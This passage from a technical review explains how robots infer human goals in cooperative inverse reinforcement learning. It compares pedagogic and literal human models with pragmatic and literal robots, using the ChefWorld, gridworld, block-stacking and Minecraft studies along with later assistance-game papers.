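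In one example, the human wants soup but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On the second turn, she waits. A literal robot assumes she acts as if the robot already knew her objective. Under that assumption, a human who wanted salad could leave the spinach to the robot, so her waiting does little to change its belief, and they fail to make the soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that if she wanted salad, she would have added spinach to make this clear, so it concludes that she wants soup. Her actions are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the robot's interpretation.

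Fisac and colleagues then increased the number of recipes to four, and the robot initially assigned each the same probability. The table shows how often each pair made the right dish.

| How reliable the human is | Literal human and literal robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

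At β = 1, the human is so erratic that neither pair does well. At β = 2.5, the pedagogic pair does about as well as the literal pair does with a perfectly rational human.

All of these humans were simulated, and each robot had a correct model of its human. The comparison also changes both partners at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the human's teaching and how much from the robot's interpretation. It shows how well a matched pair can do, but it doesn't establish that a pragmatic robot would do better with a real cook.

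### Making the calculation cheaper

The imaginary planner has to consider every possible set of instructions for the human, where each set specifies one action for each objective. If the human and the robot each have three possible actions and there are six possible objectives, there are 3⁶ = 729 sets of instructions. Pairing each set with each robot action gives 729 × 3 = 2,187 options at every step. In general, the number of options is |A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R|, where |A_H|, |Θ| and |A_R| are the numbers of human actions, objectives and robot actions.

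*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) reduced this to |A_R|, or three in the example. A plan for the robot specifies how it will respond to each action the human might take. Because the human knows her objective, the algorithm can calculate the value of each of her actions under a given plan and so which she would choose. It doesn't have to search through sets of instructions for her, and Malik and colleagues proved that it still finds the best plan.

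In a cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, the new method took 0.11 seconds and the old one took 395 seconds, so the new method was about 3,500 times faster. With two recipes, it was about 60 times faster. With four or more, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved games with up to six recipes in under half a second. These games are tiny, although an approximate version also handled one with about ten billion states.

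The method also works for many kinds of imperfect human, as long as a rule such as Boltzmann rationality gives the probability of each action from the values of her options. This makes it more general than the 2017 solution, which also was not guaranteed to find the best plan because it approximated the robot's belief on a grid.

### Which action means what

In one of the solutions Malik and colleagues describe, the human again signals what she wants by waiting. She wants a sandwich, made from meat and two portions of bread, or a soup, made from meat, bread and two portions of tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat. If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes, and if she wants a sandwich, she waits, whereas in ChefWorld waiting meant that the human wanted soup.

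Malik and colleagues say that preparing an ingredient would be more likely than waiting to confuse the robot. But going by the recipes alone, slicing bread should work just as well as waiting if the robot takes it to mean a sandwich. The solution appears to be one of several possible conventions, and a person might reasonably expect a different one.

Fisac and colleagues give a simpler example of the problem. A human can press a red or a blue button to ask a robot for a red or a blue object. The obvious convention is that each button requests the object of its own colour. But if she expects the robot to bring the red object when she presses blue, she will press blue when she wants red, and the robot will be right to bring the red object. Both conventions are fixed points and work perfectly, so maximising reward doesn't determine which one to use. The line game had the same problem with its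 mirror-image codes. People tend to settle on whichever convention stands out, but Fisac and colleagues left open how a robot should identify it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive a convention by starting with a human who acts as if she were alone, much as the 2014 model starts with random examples. They calculate how a literal robot would respond to her, then how a pedagogic human would act with that robot, and then how a pragmatic robot should interpret the pedagogic human.

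In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and have one more each to place. One target shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants both at the side, but the robot gives this shape a probability of only 0.25. If she places her block at the side, a literal robot raises the probability to just 0.4, because it expects a literal human who wanted the other shape to do the same half the time. It then puts its own block on top and spoils the shape. Her only other move, placing her block on top, would also spoil the shape, so she cannot correct the robot. A pragmatic robot expects someone who wanted the other shape to start on top, where her meaning would be clear, so when she places her block at the side, it concludes that she wants both blocks there.

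Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal solution if every objective has its own signalling actions and signalling does not reduce the team's reward. The calculation requires the pedagogic human to imagine a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. If the literal robot always did what seemed best to it, both of the human's actions in the example above would lead to the same wrong shape, and she would have no reason to prefer either.

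### Can the robot tell every objective apart?

Wang and colleagues object that methods like the 2017 one choose the best action for each objective separately. If two objectives have the same best action, the robot can't infer from that action which of them the human has. They argue that this becomes a serious concern when there are many objectives.

The objection doesn't apply to the human in Fisac and colleagues' model, who chooses probabilistically, as Wang and colleagues themselves say in the same passage. Even if two objectives share a best action, she will usually choose it more often under one than under the other, so her choice gives the robot some evidence. Only the robot always picks its best action, and it has no private objective to communicate. Wang and colleagues also classify Fisac and colleagues' method as a single round of reasoning, although its equations define a fixed point.

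The objection is stronger when the human is nearly perfect, because small differences in how often she chooses each action then disappear. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this case "split leverage" and leave it for future work. Even then, confusing two objectives does no harm if the same help is best for both, as with θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.3 in the paperclip game.

### Learning the human's behaviour from data

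A robot can also learn how people act from recordings, so it doesn't have to calculate a convention. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) did this in *AssistanceZero*, using a building game based on Minecraft in which an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. They first chose a fixed model of the human, then trained the assistant to respond to it as well as possible, so the two did not have to reach a teaching equilibrium.

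The model of the human builder was chosen by comparing simulated builders with real people. Simulated builders trained only to maximise reward, including one that approximated Boltzmann rationality, predicted people's actions poorly and built much faster than people did. Those trained to imitate 18 recorded sessions by five people predicted actions far better but built too slowly. The most useful models for training the assistant combined imitation with planning.

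Human players needed significantly fewer building actions with the resulting assistant than they did alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an AI assistant trained to imitate that expert. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the other misplaced blocks, so it had learned to use a correction as evidence about the rest of the house.

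Laidlaw and colleagues trained their reward-maximising builders to work alone, so the poor predictions are evidence against the literal model of the human. They did not test a pedagogic model, in which the human tracks what the assistant believes.

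## When the robot is wrong about whether the human is teaching

A designer often can't know whether people will teach a robot or just do the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which wrong assumption does more harm. In their example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and watches a person walk to a goal to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed too. If the grass is off limits, the person takes the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed.

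Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that the grass is allowed, then sees the human take the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability to 1/3. A pragmatic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have crossed the grass if it were allowed. If the human is literal, the pragmatic robot infers too much, since she may just have happened to take the pavement. The literal robot infers too little from a pedagogic human, because it still thinks the grass might be allowed after her choice has ruled that out.

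### Ranking the four pairings

Let U(H, R) be the payoff that a human H and a robot R earn together, either as reward or as the accuracy of the robot's inference. H₀ is the literal human and R₀ is the literal robot, which responds to her as well as possible. H₁ is the pedagogic human, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. R₁ is the pragmatic robot, which responds to H₁ as well as possible. Milli and Dragan proved that

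$$U(H_0, R_1) \le U(H_0, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_1)$$

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

- R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ can't do better with her.
- H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, by assumption.
- R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ can't do better with her.

In any game where both players receive the same payoff, a pragmatic robot with a literal human never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human.

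For the grass example, the table gives the average squared error of the robot's probability that the grass is allowed, assuming it is allowed half the time.

| Human | Robot | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.056 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.167 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 0.250 |

### Which robot to build

The designer can choose the robot but not the human. The two mismatches in the ranking involve different humans, one who teaches and one who doesn't, so which robot is better on average depends on what share of people teach. In the grass example, the pragmatic robot has the lower average error if more than 60% of people teach.

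Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to this debate by arguing that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. Suppose a literal robot in their block game initially assigns probability b to the shape that needs both remaining blocks at the side. After the human places her block there, the robot's probability for that shape is at most 2b/(1 + b). This stays below one half whenever b is less than 1/3, however rational the robot assumes she is, so she can't get that shape. With a pragmatic robot, she can always get either shape if she knows how to signal it.

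That control comes with more mistakes when people don't signal. Suppose b is 0.25 and a quarter of people really do want both blocks at the side. The literal robot always completes the other shape, so it is right 75% of the time with either kind of human. The pragmatic robot is right every time with pedagogic humans but only 62.5% of the time with literal ones, because half of the literal humans who want the other shape happen to start at the side. These figures agree with the ranking, but the pragmatic robot is still the better choice if more than a third of people teach.

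The proof also compares only neighbouring levels of reasoning, so it supports a narrower claim than "literal robots are more robust". Fisac and colleagues' robot is at an equilibrium, which may be many levels up. Two of the inequalities still hold at equilibrium, because each robot is still the best response to its own human. But an equilibrium human is not guaranteed to do better with a literal robot than a literal human would.

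The game with red and blue buttons provides a counterexample. Suppose a literal human presses the button matching the object she wants 60% of the time. A literal robot assumes the colours match, so it is right 60% of the time with her. Suppose also that the equilibrium uses the swapped convention, in which blue means red. An equilibrium human paired with the literal robot always gets the wrong object, while a literal human paired with the equilibrium robot gets the right one 40% of the time. This reverses the order of the two mismatches. The counterexample shows a limit of the proof's logic, but it doesn't show that equilibrium robots do better with real people.

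The assumption that the human improves could also fail in practice, since someone who tries to teach may do it badly.

### When people try to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from an experiment by Ho, Littman and colleagues, reported in *Showing versus Doing* (2016). Sixty people moved around a grid to reach a goal worth ten points. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or deducted two points per visit, which gives eight possible reward functions.

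Ho and colleagues told two groups of participants which colours were safe. Both groups then earned points, but the researchers told one group that another person would watch their route and use what they learned from it on a different grid. The learner's points would count towards the demonstrator's bonus. The researchers excluded two people with missing data from the analysis.

People who were teaching visited a wider range of safe colours and spent more of their time on coloured tiles. They also went back and forth over tiles more often, with 1.38 revisits on average against 0.10 in the other group. Both groups earned about the same number of points. Unlike in the paperclip game, people could teach without losing points, because stepping on safe tiles carried no penalty.

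A standard IRL algorithm learned the true rewards better from the teaching group. So in this task, people who tried to teach helped a literal learner, as the middle inequality requires.

Ho and colleagues also adapted the teacher's equation from the 2014 model, replacing examples with routes. The adapted model described the teaching group better than a model of ordinary planning did. When they fitted it separately for each of the eight reward functions, the best value of α was 1 for five of them and 5, 10 or 20 for the others.

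For their robots, Milli and Dragan used a later version of this model, in which the human gets a bonus whenever the literal robot becomes more confident in the true reward function θ:

$$r' = r + \kappa\,\big[b'(\theta) - b(\theta)\big]$$

Here r is her ordinary reward for a move, b and b′ are the literal robot's beliefs before and after the move, and κ sets how much she cares about teaching. The pragmatic robot assumes she acts this way. After watching a route, each robot guesses the reward function it considers most likely of the eight.

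With simulated teachers, the pragmatic robot was more accurate than the literal one. With real people, the two mismatches ranked in the predicted order, and the difference between them was significant. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly. The safest reading is that pragmatic interpretation had no detectable benefit, even in the conditions meant to suit it.

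One reason may be that some people in the teaching group weren't teaching. The literal model fit 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy barely changed.

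In another model, each person switches between literal and pedagogic moves. The best single estimate for the group was that everyone made pedagogic moves half the time, and under that estimate the pragmatic robot was still 97% accurate. With a separate estimate for each person, accuracy fell to 90% again. Differences between people therefore seem to reduce the robot's accuracy more than inconsistency within each person does.

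This explains only part of the result, because a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. The rest must come from other ways people depart from the model. They may use rules of thumb, as many teachers in the network task did, or invent signals that the model doesn't include. In Ho and colleagues' other experiment, people showing someone the way to a corner goal changed direction more often than people just going there, although the model had predicted no difference. A robot that looks for meaning in every choice is more likely to misread a signal like this.

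### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to remedy this by giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people, the one that switches between literal and pedagogic moves. This model predicted people's actions far better than either pure model, but the robot's guesses about their rewards did not improve.

This can happen because inferring a goal depends on how much more likely an action is under one goal than under another. A model can predict people better by capturing habits they have regardless of their goal, such as keeping to the left of a path, but these habits are no evidence of what they want. The model that predicts better can even give worse inferences.

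Milli and Dragan show this with nine observations of people who have goal A or goal B and take action x, y or z. The table gives the observed counts and two models' probabilities, which differ only for goal B.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed with goal A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Observed with goal B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, goal A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, goal B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, goal B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

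Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly and gives the nine actions four times the probability that model 2 does. Under both models, x or z reveals the goal with certainty, so the robot's inferences differ only for the three y observations. The robot assumes that the goals are equally likely beforehand. Under model 1, it gives each goal a probability of 1/2 after seeing y, so it assigns the three correct answers together a probability of (1/2)³ = 1/8. Under model 2, it gives A a probability of 1/3 and B 2/3. One of the three people had goal A and two had goal B, so the three correct answers together get a higher probability, (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27.

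The paper prints the last term as (2/3)³, which would make model 2 worse and contradict the claim. But its table of probabilities gives (2/3)², so the claim is correct.

But the example also depends on the robot treating the two goals as equally common, when goal B occurs twice as often as goal A in the data. If the robot used the true frequencies, model 1 would also give B a probability of 2/3 after y and do as well as model 2. Model 2 does better only because its error about behaviour cancels the robot's error about how common the goals are. The example proves that better prediction doesn't guarantee better inference, but it doesn't establish why the pragmatic robot struggled in the gridworld.

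### Cooking with the wrong kind of human

Malik and colleagues had already simulated mismatches in their cooking game, which has three ingredients and four recipes. Unlike the ChefWorld comparison, their simulations varied the human and the robot separately. The table gives the percentage of games in which each pair made the right recipe. "Noisy" means Boltzmann-rational.

| Actual human | Robot expects rational teacher | Robot expects noisy teacher | Robot expects rational literal human | Robot expects noisy literal human |
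|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Noisy teacher | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 |
| Rational literal human | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| Noisy literal human | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 |

Averaged over the four robots, pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time when the human taught. When she did not, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and 41% if she was noisy. The robot's assumption about the human mattered much less. When the human taught, a literal robot that expected a rational human did as well as the pragmatic robots, so most of the benefit in this game came from the human's teaching rather than from the robot's interpretation of it.

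Small differences in the table are probably noise. For instance, a pragmatic robot scored 74% with a rational literal human, while the robot designed for that human scored 70%. If each robot is the best response to the human it expects, the pragmatic robot can't really be better with that human.

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot with 12 people, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. Each person cooked with two virtual robots, one pragmatic and one literal, in games with two, three, four and five possible recipes. In each game, the robot and the person took two moves each, and the robot went first. The experimenters told people which robot was which, describing the pragmatic one as a "student" that expected to be taught and the literal one as an "observer" that would learn by watching.

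Across all the games, the pragmatic robot's advantage was not quite significant (p = 0.08). It did significantly better than the literal robot when there were five recipes, and about the same when there were fewer. Ten of the 12 people preferred it, although the labels may have influenced them.

Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots. One said they chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. If most people were teaching both robots, the five-recipe result suggests that pragmatic interpretation can help with real teachers, although it didn't in the gridworld. Short games with few possible actions may leave people less room to depart from the model. But the pilot doesn't test what happens when the robot is wrong about the human, because people knew which robot expected teaching. The five-recipe comparison also included only 12 games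 with each robot.

### Human models since 2025

In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a 2026 conference paper, Li, Shi and colleagues still model the human as pedagogic but drop the assumption that she knows what the robot believes. She starts with 100 guesses about its belief and gives more weight to those that would explain its actions. However, the robot still treats her estimate as correct when it chooses its own action.

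Li and colleagues tested this only with simulated humans, who were Boltzmann-rational as the method assumes. A higher β means the human chooses the best action more reliably. With β = 10, the human's estimate of the robot's belief became accurate sooner than with β = 5, but the robot ended up less sure of what the human wanted. They suggest that highly rational humans take fewer actions that teach. This reliability therefore affects what the robot learns even when people are all trying to teach.

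*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) prescribes the human's behaviour instead of predicting it. In its repeated game, the human's preference can change each round. She runs an algorithm that plans for both players and carries out her half of the plan, while the assistant uses the rewards it sees to learn how to respond. Over many rounds, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction. The results are purely theoretical and apply to people only if they follow the algorithm.

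The Minecraft assistant from Laidlaw and colleagues learned from a model of the human that combined imitation with planning. The model does not require the human to teach, but in half of the recorded sessions a person was building alongside a human assistant, so it could learn any teaching behavior that occurred. It also uses the player's earlier actions, which may help it represent different kinds of people.

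Pure imitation predicted real players' individual actions slightly better than the chosen model did, but after ten minutes it had finished only 41% of a house, compared with 75% for the chosen model and 80% for real people. The most predictive human model was therefore not the most useful one in practice, although the cause was probably small errors building up over time rather than the inference problem described above.

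Similar difficulties arise when people correct a program that labels parts of an image. In *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, a review of such systems, Sporring (2026) warns that a wrong assumption about how people teach can remove the benefit of modelling the teacher. One method compares the example a teacher chose with labelled alternatives, but in these systems the alternatives usually have no labels.

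Milli and Dragan also suggested making robots easier to teach rather than better at reading teachers. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) do something close to this in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*. Their human teaches by choosing two behaviours and showing which is better. The robot takes each pair literally, giving less weight to reward functions that contradict it without considering why she chose those two behaviours.

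A teacher who knows the answer can pick a pair that rules out three quarters of the remaining possibilities, while a robot choosing its own question can expect to rule out at most half. In simulation, a teacher with perfect knowledge of the robot's belief needed about half as many rounds as a robot that asked its own questions. This advantage shrank when four teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons, because they repeated things the robot already knew.

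The robot can correct a teacher's outdated idea of what it knows by showing her a pair that fits its own belief. For example, if someone else has taught it that the mug goes behind the plate, it can show her this so that she teaches something new. It chooses the most useful pair using a model of what she thinks it knows. If that model is wrong, the robot may waste her time, but it should not mislead her about what it has learned, because it shows only pairs that fit its belief.

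Mirenzi and Admoni tested this with 101 people, who took turns with a simulated teacher. The robot's final belief was closer to the true reward when it chose pairs this way than when it showed nothing or summarised its average belief. The improvement from people's own lessons alone was greater with the chosen pairs than with nothing, but not greater than with the summary. The study therefore gives good evidence that people teach better when a robot shows them what it knows, but weaker evidence that the robot needs to work out what they think it knows.
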